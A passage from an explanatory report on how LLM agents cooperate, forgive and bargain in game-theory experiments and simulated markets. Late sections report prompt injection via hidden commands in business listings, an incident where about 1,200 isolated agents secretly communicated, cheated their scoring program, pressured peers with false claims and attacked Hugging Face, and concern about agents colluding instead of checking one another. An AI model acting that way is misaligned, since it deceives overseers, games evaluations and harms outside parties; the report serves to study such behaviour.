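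The researchers count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so the cooperation rate doesn't reflect how much a model gave. Claude gave 10 tokens on average and GPT-4o gave 9.95. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 12 but contributed in only 96% of rounds, so it ranks above Claude by amount and below it by cooperation rate. In a second run of the same condition, Gemini's cooperation rate was 55.5%, which suggests that small differences between models mean little here.

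| Study and measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros, cooperation in the final tournament | 96% | 96% | 93% |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros, forgiveness after being exploited | 63% | 47% | 9% |
| Affonso, range of cooperation rates | 39–72% | 2–54% | 8–57% |
| Seyedin and colleagues, share of tokens contributed | 50% | 50% | 60% |

Anthropic's models rank first or close to first on most of these measures. Google's were the least forgiving in the final tournament, and the Gemini 3 models were among the least forgiving in Affonso's study. OpenAI's ranking varies most, in large part because the studies tested models of different ages. Payne and Alloui-Cros tested GPT-4o Mini, which is also one of the more cooperative OpenAI models in Affonso's data. *Do LLMs Possess Strategic Intelligence?* tested twelve models in similar tournaments and found that most kept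 cooperating even in short games. Only GPT-5-mini adapted well to the length of the game, which GPT-4o Mini had failed to do.

A tournament at Microsoft had the widest range of classical opponents. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models against 240 strategies, with the usual payoffs and either 50 rounds or a 5% chance of ending after each round. They report that the models did at least as well as the best classical strategies and were nice, retaliatory and generous.

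This result deserves little weight. The paper never names the models, and it contradicts itself on whether they adapted to a change in the opponent's strategy faster or more slowly than ten human participants. It also reports an average payoff of 4.25 for models that cooperated in 81% of moves, but with these payoffs a player that cooperates that often can earn at most about 3.4 a round.

### Does more reasoning make models less generous?

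Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models that do this with related ones that don't. Each model played 100 one-off games of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Model without reasoning, and its counterpart with reasoning | Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning |
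|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100% | 96% |

When researchers made GPT-4o reason in steps before a one-off group game, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% with fifteen steps. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest". Some of the fall may therefore come from the goal the steps introduced.

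Because the game was played only once, the reasoning models made the better choice for a principal that cares only about its own earnings. The results of the repeated game are more worrying. Li and Shirado had groups of four play for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o players, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. Players were told only that future interactions were uncertain, so o1 had little reason to expect cooperation to increase its earnings.

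*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) found a similar gap in a 15-round group game. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens a round and could join a group whose members rewarded and punished one another. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and GPT-4o 13.7. Among the reasoning models, o1-preview contributed 9.2 and o1-mini 5.4.

Their results for o3-mini show the opposite. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. However, its payoff fell from 43.7 to 41.5 to 37.0 tokens a round, probably because its players increasingly punished others instead of rewarding them. A group in which nobody contributed or punished would have earned 40.

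Some reasoning models also withhold help when they would lose nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested agents under this condition, in a task with no market. In their private reasoning, o3 and GPT-5-mini still began to treat information as something to trade, and o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times. The paper concludes that these failures were deliberate, whereas GPT-4.1-mini did badly because it was less competent.

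Affonso's data contain three pairs of models that differ mainly in reasoning, and across these pairs reasoning had almost no overall effect on cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8% of moves without extended thinking and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 28.5% without reasoning to 26.5% with it. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model, cooperated in 36.6% of moves, compared with 31.0% for DeepSeek V3.

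A better explanation for these mixed results is that reasoning makes models follow the incentives in the prompt more closely. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* supports this. The reasoning models it tested responded more to the counterpart's strategy than the other models did. In a harmony game, where cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does, every reasoning model cooperated 100% of the time, while the others did not. So a designer who asks a reasoning model to place a single order, without mentioning later deals, should expect it to over-order. Stating how likely another deal is would give the model a reason to cooperate.

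### How much depends on the set-up

A single cooperation rate is a poor guide to how a model behaves, because the rate can vary widely with the game and with how many past rounds the model sees. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 20% of moves in Affonso's games but contributed 94% of its tokens in the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used. In the prisoner's dilemma of *The Memory Curse* (2026), it cooperated 100% of the time, whether it saw no past rounds or 80. In another game from that paper, Llama 4 Scout cooperated in 99% of moves when it saw three past rounds and in none when it saw five. Both models answered without explicit reasoning, and the paper attributes such swings to instability rather than retaliation.

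Telling a model how similar its counterpart is can reverse its behaviour. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models this similarity as a percentage. Six of them always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. This makes some sense, because an agent facing a near copy of itself can expect the copy to choose as it does. But an opaque counterpart could claim to be similar to get cooperation and then defect. An agent should treat such a claim like any other message from a stranger, unless someone it trusts has verified it.

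Other details have much less effect, such as telling models that their partners would change, as Gao and Raffo did in their experiment. Affonso planned to vary the cover story, the stated goal and the model's personality, but didn't do so on a large scale. The 48-fold range between models therefore comes from one style of prompt with no other instructions, whereas a deployed purchasing agent would have pages of instructions.

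Communication can matter as much as the choice of model. When Seyedin and colleagues let players post public messages, Claude's average contribution rose from 10 tokens to all 20. Private messages were less reliable at raising contributions. Gemini contributed in 31.5% of rounds when players could only message privately, compared with 55.5% when they couldn't communicate.

### Training a disposition in

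If instructions don't produce the desired disposition, a developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, using a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing.

The researchers first tried to change the model's behaviour by describing its character in the prompt as either purely self-interested or partly moral. Both versions kept cooperating at high rates and took little account of the payoffs. The researchers then trained two versions of GPT-4o on 400 examples each. Every example gave a set of payoffs, worked through the calculation and ended with the best strategy. For the "rational" version, the best strategy was the one with the highest expected payoff for the player.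 The examples for the "moral" version gave equal weight to that payoff and to what the player would earn if everyone acted as it did.

| Share who cooperate | Moving first | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Rational version | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Moral version | 98% | 89% | 6% |

So a few hundred examples were enough to remove the model's habit of returning cooperation. The moral version also learned more than a rule to be nice. It always returned cooperation in five of the six payoff sets, but did so only 32% of the time in the sixth, where the two players would get 45 each by cooperating, or 90 and 10 if one exploited the other. Since each player was equally likely to move first, players following a rule that produced the uneven result would average 50 each, and the moral version seems to have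 taken that into account.

The rational version made the mistake of always cooperating when it moved first, even though it estimated only about a 50% chance that the other player would cooperate in return. With the payoffs just described, its own estimates imply that it would earn an expected 27.5 points by cooperating and about 50 by defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that their training examples included too many cases in which cooperating first was correct. The training also carried over only partly to other games. In a game where one player can invest money with another, a purely self-interested recipient would keep all of it, but the rational version returned money 55% of the time.

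None of the 400 examples involved a repeated relationship, so this experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning could teach a particular forgiveness rate. But it shows that a model can learn the wrong opening move along with the right reply, so developers should test the two separately. A game as simple as the monthly sensor order may not need training. A few lines of ordinary code can apply GTFT to the distributor's published figures while the model reads and writes the messages, so a new model version would change the agent's writing without changing how much it orders.

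## Does generosity last as the number of agents grows?

A market can gain many agents without losing cooperation if the agents still deal in pairs, but cooperation is much harder to sustain when many agents share one resource. Researchers study large populations by having a model write the agents' code, which can then play thousands of rounds without another call to the model. A developer who wants fixed code to place orders can use the same method.

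### Pairs within a population

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the sensor game's payoffs. For each of three prompt styles, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, and ChatGPT-4o translated them all into Python. Each agent in the simulation has one of these three attitudes and, in each match of 1,000 rounds, plays a random strategy from the 25 for its attitude.

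Twelve agents play one another. The simulation then copies one agent, chosen with probability proportional to its score, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. This repeats until all 12 have the same attitude. An attitude with no advantage would take over in a fraction of runs equal to its starting share, so aggressive agents would take over in a third of runs if they started as four of the 12, and in two thirds if they started as eight.

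Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied the method to GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, again with three prompts each. One prompt described the game directly, one disguised it as a situation such as a trade negotiation, and one had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt. Each of the twelve combinations of model and prompt had 500 runs. The table gives the lowest and highest share of runs that aggressive agents won. With noise, each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

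| Starting population | Expected by chance | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

When each type of agent started in equal numbers and there was no noise, cooperative agents won most often in ten of the twelve combinations, and neutral agents were slightly ahead in the other two. But the neutral strategies mostly behaved like the cooperative ones, so the low figures for aggressive agents matter more than the gap between cooperative and neutral agents.

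The cooperative agents reciprocated both cooperation and defection. Willis and colleagues describe the cooperative and neutral strategies in their study as broadly similar to tit-for-tat. In the later study, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperative strategies cooperated in only 9% of moves against its aggressive ones. These results support opening with cooperation and retaliating against defection, but they provide little evidence about how often to forgive.

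Aggressive agents also lost partly because the models wrote poor strategies for them, and a developer who asks for better ones may well get them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's first aggressive strategies averaged 1.89 points a round against cooperative strategies, which averaged 2.98 against each other. After the model criticised and rewrote them, the aggressive strategies averaged 2.82. When aggressive agents started as the majority and there was no noise, the rewriting raised their share of wins from 12% to 59%.

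With noise and an aggressive majority, only three combinations ended above the 67% expected by chance, all of them with Google's models. The paper's text counts two, but its results show three. So noise mostly removed the cooperative agents' advantage without giving aggressive agents much of one. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise can hide aggression, because a defection might be an accident. Their payoffs suggest a simpler cause, which is that cooperative agents scored less with each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies, written from the direct prompt, averaged 2.99 points with each other without noise and 2.07 with it. Two TFT agents would average 2.25 with noise. The aggressive strategies' average against cooperative ones rose only from 1.42 to 1.45. The obvious fix would be more forgiveness, but neither study varied it.

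The starting mix can also decide which agents win. In some runs, eight of the twelve agents started with ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies from the direct prompt. The model's payoffs imply that, with this mix, aggressive and cooperative agents both average 1.94 points a round. Aggressive agents won 66% of these runs, almost exactly the two-thirds expected by chance. With fewer aggressive agents at the start, cooperative agents would have had the advantage.

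*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* tested a group larger than the very small market of twelve agents, following 50 GPT-4o agents for 100 generations as they played the repeated prisoner's dilemma on different networks. Cooperation persisted on every network, but its stability depended heavily on how the network connected the agents. This fits the theory, in which large populations favour partners over rivals. An agent playing in pairs can retaliate against the one that defected, however many others there are.

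### Why retaliation weakens in a group

Suppose 64 companies buy from the distributor, which now publishes only how many of them over-ordered. An agent that retaliates by over-ordering hurts every other company, including those that ordered properly. The other agents can't tell its retaliation from a new offence, so they may retaliate in turn. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1988 that it is very hard for reciprocity to evolve among self-interested agents in large groups. *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* also describes reciprocity as harder to establish among many players than between two.

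In the public goods game, larger groups need many more retaliators to cancel the gain from defecting. Each of n players receives one unit a round and either contributes it or defects by keeping it. Contributions double, and all n players share the result equally. A contributor gets back only 2/n of its own unit, so a player gains 1 − 2/n by defecting. Each player who retaliates by withholding its own unit takes 2/n from the defector. Cancelling the gain therefore takes one retaliator in a group of four and 31 in a group of 64.

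Proportional tit-for-tat, a natural version of TFT for groups, cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the other agents that cooperated in the last round. In a group of 64, one mistake lowers the chance of cooperation by 1/63 for each of the 63 other agents, which causes one further defection on average. As with a pair of TFT agents, the retaliation doesn't fade. A forgiving version cooperates with probability q whenever the plain version would defect. Each mistake then causes fewer than one further defection on average, so the retaliation dies out.

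The forgiveness rate again has an upper limit. If the game goes on indefinitely and a share e of moves goes wrong, defecting doesn't pay as long as

(1 − 2e)(1 − q) ≥ (n − 1)(n − 2)/(n² − 2n + 2).

The left side is the average number of defections that one defection causes in the next round, and the right side is the smallest number that deters a self-interested player from defecting. The table assumes a 1% error rate.

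| Group size | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all the others cooperate when they all mean to | 97% | 86% | 53% | 8% |
| Retaliators needed to cancel one defector's gain | 1 | 7 | 31 | 127 |
| Highest safe forgiveness rate | 0.39 | 0.05 | None | None |

With a 1% error rate, proportional tit-for-tat can't deter defection in groups of more than 51, even if it never forgives. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* simulated proportional, extortionate and generous strategies in groups, and also found that their success depends critically on group size. In small groups, they behaved much as they do in the prisoner's dilemma.

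A stricter rule fails for a different reason. In a group of 64 where every agent cooperates only when all the others did, someone's mistake sets off retaliation in about half of all rounds. If each agent instead ignored up to three defections among the other 63, accidents alone would set off retaliation only about once in 260 rounds. But three companies could then over-order every month without punishment. Unlike an exploiter in a pair, which uses up only its counterpart's forgiveness, they would use up the whole group's, so any accident by another company would trigger retaliation.

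### When 512 users copy the most successful

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who choose agents for group games and copy other users who earn more. Each game lasts 20 rounds, and an agent sees only how many others cooperated in the previous round.

One game is the public goods game above. In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group contributes, and an agent that doesn't contribute keeps 1 more point either way. In the common pool game, agents harvest a stock that regrows, and each can take a modest share or twice as much. If everyone takes double in the same round, nothing is left to regrow.

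For each game, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies when told to be collective, in words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and 512 when told to be selfish. Some of the collective strategies are generous in this report's sense. A typical one from Claude for the public goods game starts by contributing and always contributes when at least half of the others did. When fewer than a tenth did, it still contributes a quarter of the time.

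Each of 512 users starts with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. In every generation, each user's agent plays four games in random groups of either 4 or 64. Users then copy one another's model and attitude by the rule Tkadlec and colleagues used, which favours higher earners. Occasionally, they change their model or attitude at random. The researchers ran this simulation 100 times for each game and group size. Each run lasted 2,000 generations, and they averaged the results from the last 100 generations. In the table, 0% welfare is the least a group could earn in total and 100% is the most.

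| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare in groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare in groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Users with collective agents, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Users with collective agents, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

The 23% score for collective risk is no better than the 4% for public goods. In the collective risk game, the worst outcome is missing the target by one contributor, so a group of 64 in which nobody contributes still scores 24%.

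Within any of these groups, agents that cooperate less in a round earn more than those that cooperate more, so collective agents can spread only if groups with many of them do much better than other groups. Small groups make that possible because their makeup varies more. If half of all users chose collective agents, 1 in 16 four-agent groups would consist entirely of collective agents, but almost no 64-agent groups would.

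The attitude a model is instructed to take only roughly predicts how its strategies behave. Gemini's "selfish" strategies opened with cooperation more readily than the other models' did, and they kept small groups' common pool in good condition. When the researchers made users respond more strongly to differences in earnings in the common pool game with groups of four, 87% of users ended up with selfish Gemini agents, and welfare rose to 94%. In groups of 64, welfare reached only 50% even when every agent used one of Gemini's collective strategies.

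The researchers still found the contrast between small and large groups in their other checks. When they made selection four times weaker or four times stronger, welfare was between 1% and 26% in groups of 64, compared with 49% to 94% in groups of four. Playing 16 games per generation instead of four made almost no difference.

But the public goods game changes in two ways as the group grows. Retaliation becomes harder to direct at defectors, and the incentive to contribute shrinks, because a contributor gets back half of its unit in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64. Contributions would have to be multiplied by 32 instead of 2 to keep that incentive the same. The games are also short enough for defection to pay off in a large group. In a group of 64, a player that defects once in the first round gains 0.97 units, and proportional TFT would reduce its payoff by only about 0.52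 over the remaining 19 rounds. In a group of four, the same player gains 0.5 and loses 1.5. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the collapse comes from group size alone.

The simulation is harsh in other respects. Agents are anonymous, can't communicate, and must keep one strategy for a whole game, although that strategy can respond to what the group does. Users look only at earnings and switch at no cost. All three models are small, and they wrote the strategies with little reasoning. Willis and colleagues say their results show where copying leads, but not how soon a real market would get there.

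Some shared resources do look like this. Willis and colleagues mention AI companies' web crawlers, which took down some small code-hosting sites because each crawler downloaded as much as it could. The sensor market needn't work that way, since the distributor knows every buyer and could publish each company's orders. Contracts like those Tewolde and colleagues tested would help more than forgiveness, because they can require payment from the defector alone.

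Agents that see only the group's total can struggle to coordinate even when none of them has a reason to defect. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), groups tried to reach a common target with feedback only on the group as a whole. Larger groups did worse, and the decline was often steeper for language models than for people. Some people kept the same guess for a whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate. No model did this, and the models kept changing their guesses even when the group was close to the target.

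### A bigger market with the same group size

Huynh and colleagues varied the number of agents in the population but kept each group at six. Each player in their disaster game starts with 40 units, and the group has ten rounds to pay 120 into the fund. If it falls short, there is a fixed probability that the players lose whatever they kept. They measured what five models earned in different mixtures, then simulated selection among the models.

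In a population of only six agents, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least relative to the others in its group. At a 90% risk of disaster, groups reached the target in 47% of games under selection, compared with 76% if the models had been chosen at random. With 30 agents in random groups of six, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly an equal share. The favoured model changed at a population of seven or eight.

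An agent that contributes less than the rest of its group earns more than they do, even if the group fails. If the population is a single group, the agent competes only with those members, but in a larger population, an agent that makes its groups fail also competes with agents from groups that succeeded. This supports the view that more agents can help cooperation if groups stay small. However, Qwen3 won in both populations at low risk, and the result for larger populations didn't hold when selection was weak or when the researchers removed some of the models.

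Paying more than a fair share led others to free-ride. Grok 4.20 contributed the most and earned less than every model it played with. GPT-5.6 Luna usually paid about 20 units, but it paid 10.5 when the other five players were all Grok. Grok's generosity helped groups succeed, but its own principal bore much of the cost.

### Advice passed from one generation to the next

In an earlier experiment, agents had information about individuals, which the 512 users' agents lacked. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 copies of one model play a donation game in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. In each of 12 rounds, one agent in every pair could give up some of its resources, and the other received twice that amount. No agent met the same partner again. A donor could see what share the recipient had last given, and what the recipient's earlier partner had given before that, up to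 three steps back.

After each game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and this went on for ten generations. The researchers ran the experiment five times for each model. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative and GPT-4o became less cooperative, while some populations of Gemini 1.5 Flash improved and then declined sharply.

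Opening donations also changed across generations. One of Claude's first-generation strategies began by donating 40%, and one from the tenth generation began with 62%. In comparable examples from GPT-4o, the opening donation fell from 20% to 6%. Generosity toward an agent with no record can therefore grow or shrink as agents pass on advice, even when they all run on the same model.

Small differences at the start seemed to matter. In Claude's three successful runs, the first generation gave 50%, 53% and 54% on average, while in the two failed runs it gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that populations that start below some threshold end in mutual defection. Five runs are too few to locate that threshold, but the tipping point in ChatGPT-4o's payoffs makes it plausible that one exists.

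Donors could also spend some of their wealth to destroy twice that amount of a recipient's. With this option, Claude's populations became richer on average, although its agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. So the option to punish individuals helps only if agents use it sparingly.

Selection may not have caused any of these changes. Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and GPT-4o's were often less generous. The models may have edited strategies in those directions regardless of what the strategies earned. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises the same problem and adds a condition without selection to its own design, to separate the effect of selection from the effect of the models' edits.

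Vallinder and Hughes got a more hopeful result for one model than the study of 512 users got for any model in large groups. Their agents could withhold a donation from one ungenerous recipient without hurting anyone else. Comparing the studies can't isolate the effect of this targeted retaliation, because they also used different models, payoffs and ways of copying.

### When many agents are copies

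Unlike people and animals, AI agents can share the same model and instructions, even when there are thousands of them. This makes them behave alike, which helps only if their shared behavior works well in a group. There is evidence that some copies cooperate easily. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents reached the target in every game that Huynh and colleagues ran, and groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did so in 98% of games. But populations made up entirely of GPT-4o agents became less generous with each generation.

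Copies of a model can also share a flaw that makes the whole group fail. In games reported by Huynh and colleagues, groups of six Qwen3-235B agents reached the target only 2% of the time. The agents paid their share for nine rounds, and then almost all of them paid nothing in the tenth. Every group would have succeeded if each agent had repeated its previous move. Adding a different model can help or harm a group of copies. Most games succeeded when one Grok agent joined five Qwen3 agents, because the Grok agent paid extra. But when one Qwen3 agent joined five Gemini agents, the groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games.

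Shared faults also affect how often mistakes occur and how many agents make them at once. Suppose 64 copies receive the same data and each has a 1% chance of misreading it. If the errors are independent, at least one agent makes a mistake in almost half of all rounds, but all 64 practically never do so together. If the copies always make the same mistake together, 99% of rounds have no mistakes and everyone defects in the other 1%. In the common pool game, one such round permanently destroys the stock, and the chance of that happening within 20 rounds is 18%. This calculation assumes an extreme case, and none of these experiments measured how often copies make the same mistake at the same moment.

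The risk that a weakness found in one copy of an agent will work on every copy is also supported only by argument so far. To learn how often a model forgives, a counterpart has to defect against it many times, and a single agent might notice. If thirty companies use the same agent, the counterpart can defect once against each without any company seeing a pattern, then exploit all thirty. The developer can repair every copy with one update, but only after someone has compared the companies' records.

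Copies of an agent are more exposed to exploitation when they share the same strategy. A forgiveness rate fixed in ordinary code is identical in every copy, while strategies that a model writes afresh for each user vary much more. In the 512-user study, Willis and colleagues found that a model's collective strategies differed from one another more than randomly generated response patterns would in eight of the nine combinations of model and game. With that much variation, an exploiter that had worked out one company's agent would know less about the next, but the developer would find it harder to check that every strategy was safe.

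## Does generosity between agents serve the people they act for?

A generous agent gives up its principal's money, time or data. When the thermostat agent forgives an over-order, its company goes short of sensors. This suggests a strict rule that an agent should concede only what it expects to recover for its principal. A purchasing manager who gave away company stock out of kindness would soon be fired, but the people who use a software agent may never notice that it made a concession.

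Supporters of generosity reply that principals deal with one another through their agents, so if all the agents treat each other harshly, the principals are worse off too.

### When every company wants the tougher agent

Suppose two agents negotiate a deal worth $100 in total to their two companies. Two fair agents agree at once and split the $100 equally. When a tough agent meets a fair one, the tough agent gets $70, the fair one gets $20, and delays use up the other $10. Two tough agents often fail to agree, so each averages $30. The table shows what one company earns.

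| | Other company sends a fair agent | Other company sends a tough agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Sends a fair agent** | $50 | $20 |
| **Sends a tough agent** | $70 | $30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both companies choose tough agents and earn $30 each, although they would earn $50 each if both chose fair agents. Neither company can earn more by changing only its own agent.

These figures are the sensor game's payoffs multiplied by ten, plus 20, so the earlier results still apply. If the companies are likely enough to bargain again and the other agent reciprocates, the best agent under the strict rule is a fair one that retaliates. The rule conflicts with the principals' common interest mainly in one-off deals and in deals with counterparts that cannot retaliate.

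A developer has more influence over one-off deals than a single company, because its model may be negotiating on both sides. Suppose the developer supplies a share m of all agents, pairs form at random, and its agents can't recognise one another. If all other agents are tough, a fair default earns its customers an average of 50m + 20(1 − m) dollars, compared with 30 for a tough default, so fairness is better when m is above 1/3. If all other agents are fair, a tough default earns 30m + 70(1 − m), which is more than the 50 from a fair default when m is below 1/2. A developer with 40% of the market would therefore serve its customers best by choosing the opposite default to the one all other agents use.

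Even if the developer had the whole market, it couldn't rely on its default alone, because any one customer would still earn more by telling its own agent to be tough. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests, but it doesn't prevent a customer from asking Claude to bargain hard.

### What people got when they asked for toughness

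The example assumes that a company can get a better price by asking for a tougher agent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), asking made little difference. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and how their agents should negotiate. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel, and the employees exchanged real goods for one of them, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

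Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. After Anthropic controlled for asking prices, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on selling prices. They also didn't lower buying prices or make a sale more likely.

The choice of model mattered more. In two of the markets, employees' agents ran on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned at random. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same one for $38. Across all items that sold more than once, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. The employees didn't notice, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair. A person can therefore lose about an eighth of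 the price on a typical deal without ever knowing it, even if they didn't choose a generous agent.

One employee told Claude that it was important to come across as nice and not as a haggler, because the other traders would be coworkers. An agent that bargained for every dollar would have served that person badly. An agent following the strict rule therefore has to consider everything its principal values, including goodwill. But these were colleagues trading spare belongings, and aggressive instructions might matter more between companies with a lot at stake.

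### Kindness, credulity and bad bargaining

When an agent gives too much away, the remedy depends on the cause. The cause is generosity if the agent knew what it was giving up and chose to give it, credulity if it believed something false, and poor bargaining if it missed a better deal.

All three happened in a small shop that Claude models ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where the customers were employees rather than other agents. *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock and set the prices. Claude gave discount codes to people who pressed for them and gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the employee discount, Claude announced that it would end the codes, then brought them back within days.

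Other losses were unrelated to kindness. The model priced metal cubes below cost because it hadn't done any research. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15, which left both the shop and the customer worse off.

In the second phase, newer Claude models ran the shop, and another AI agent acted as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, according to the December update to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). But the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It used the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, so it was a poor check on the shopkeeper's habits. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful led the models to make decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

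Employees also fooled the shopkeeper during a vote on a name for the chief executive. One of them claimed without evidence that an entire part of the company had backed a particular name. The shopkeeper believed this and ended up announcing that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. A lower forgiveness rate wouldn't have prevented that mistake. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made the model check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

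In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which agents acted for up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. Each customer's agent had to find a business with the right dishes and amenities, question the businesses' agents and pay for one of their offers. A suitable purchase was worth twice the usual price to the customer, and an unsuitable one was worth nothing. A customer who paid $20 for a typical $20 meal therefore gained $20 if it was suitable, but lost $20 if the restaurant lacked the outdoor seating they wanted.

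The agents' most consistent fault was a tendency to accept the first offer they received, which could be mistaken for softness. Even in the least biased result, they chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time, and some models took the first offer every time. Customers' total gains also fell when a search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

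In another test, businesses planted fake awards, invented reviews or hidden commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks, while hidden commands often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the cheating business. Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to agents' mistakes rather than misaligned incentives, so the agents bargained poorly and were too easily deceived. Because the agents didn't learn from earlier dealings, the experiment can't show whether rewarding a reliable business or forgiving a lapse benefits customers.

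More honest agents can also be easier to fool. Vending-Bench, a test by Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, has models run simulated vending machine businesses. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 largely gave up the deceptive negotiating of earlier versions. But *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. An agent can be honest without believing liars, so a developer could try to make the model less credulous while keeping it honest.

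### Agents that gave up their own task

In July 2026, some agents made sacrifices for other agents, though their principal had never asked them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which the research organisation METR published in August, describes what happened. OpenAI was testing the agents on separate cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and many worked together on ways to cheat the program that scored their tasks. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

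Some of the agents' experiments required one agent to risk failing its own task so that the others could learn from the result. Agents acting as recruiters looked for those with little budget left and sometimes pressured them heavily. The recruiters told some of them that they had no score left to lose because they had already seen an answer obtained by cheating. This was probably false, since the investigators understood that OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents feared.

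Researchers don't yet know why the agents did this. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three hypotheses from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. Training may make models too agreeable to resist pressure, their training text contains many examples of human solidarity, and some training may reward a whole group for its joint result. *Reward sacrifice generalizes from cooperative multi agent* argues for the group-reward explanation. But a commenter on that piece points out that one agent with a score still at stake weighed the group's benefit against its own risk and backed out, so at least some of the agents considered the risk to themselves.

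Whatever the motive, the sacrifices didn't serve OpenAI, which was trying to measure what each agent could do alone. They also contributed to an attack on an outside company. Some of the agents gave something up after another agent told them to, which is obedience rather than cooperation in the game's sense, and a tit-for-tat (TFT) agent could not have been persuaded to do the same.

Loyalty between agents is especially risky when one is supposed to check another. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) covers research that raises this concern, though some critics say the results may be due more to how the experiment was set up.

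### When the cooperating agents are sellers

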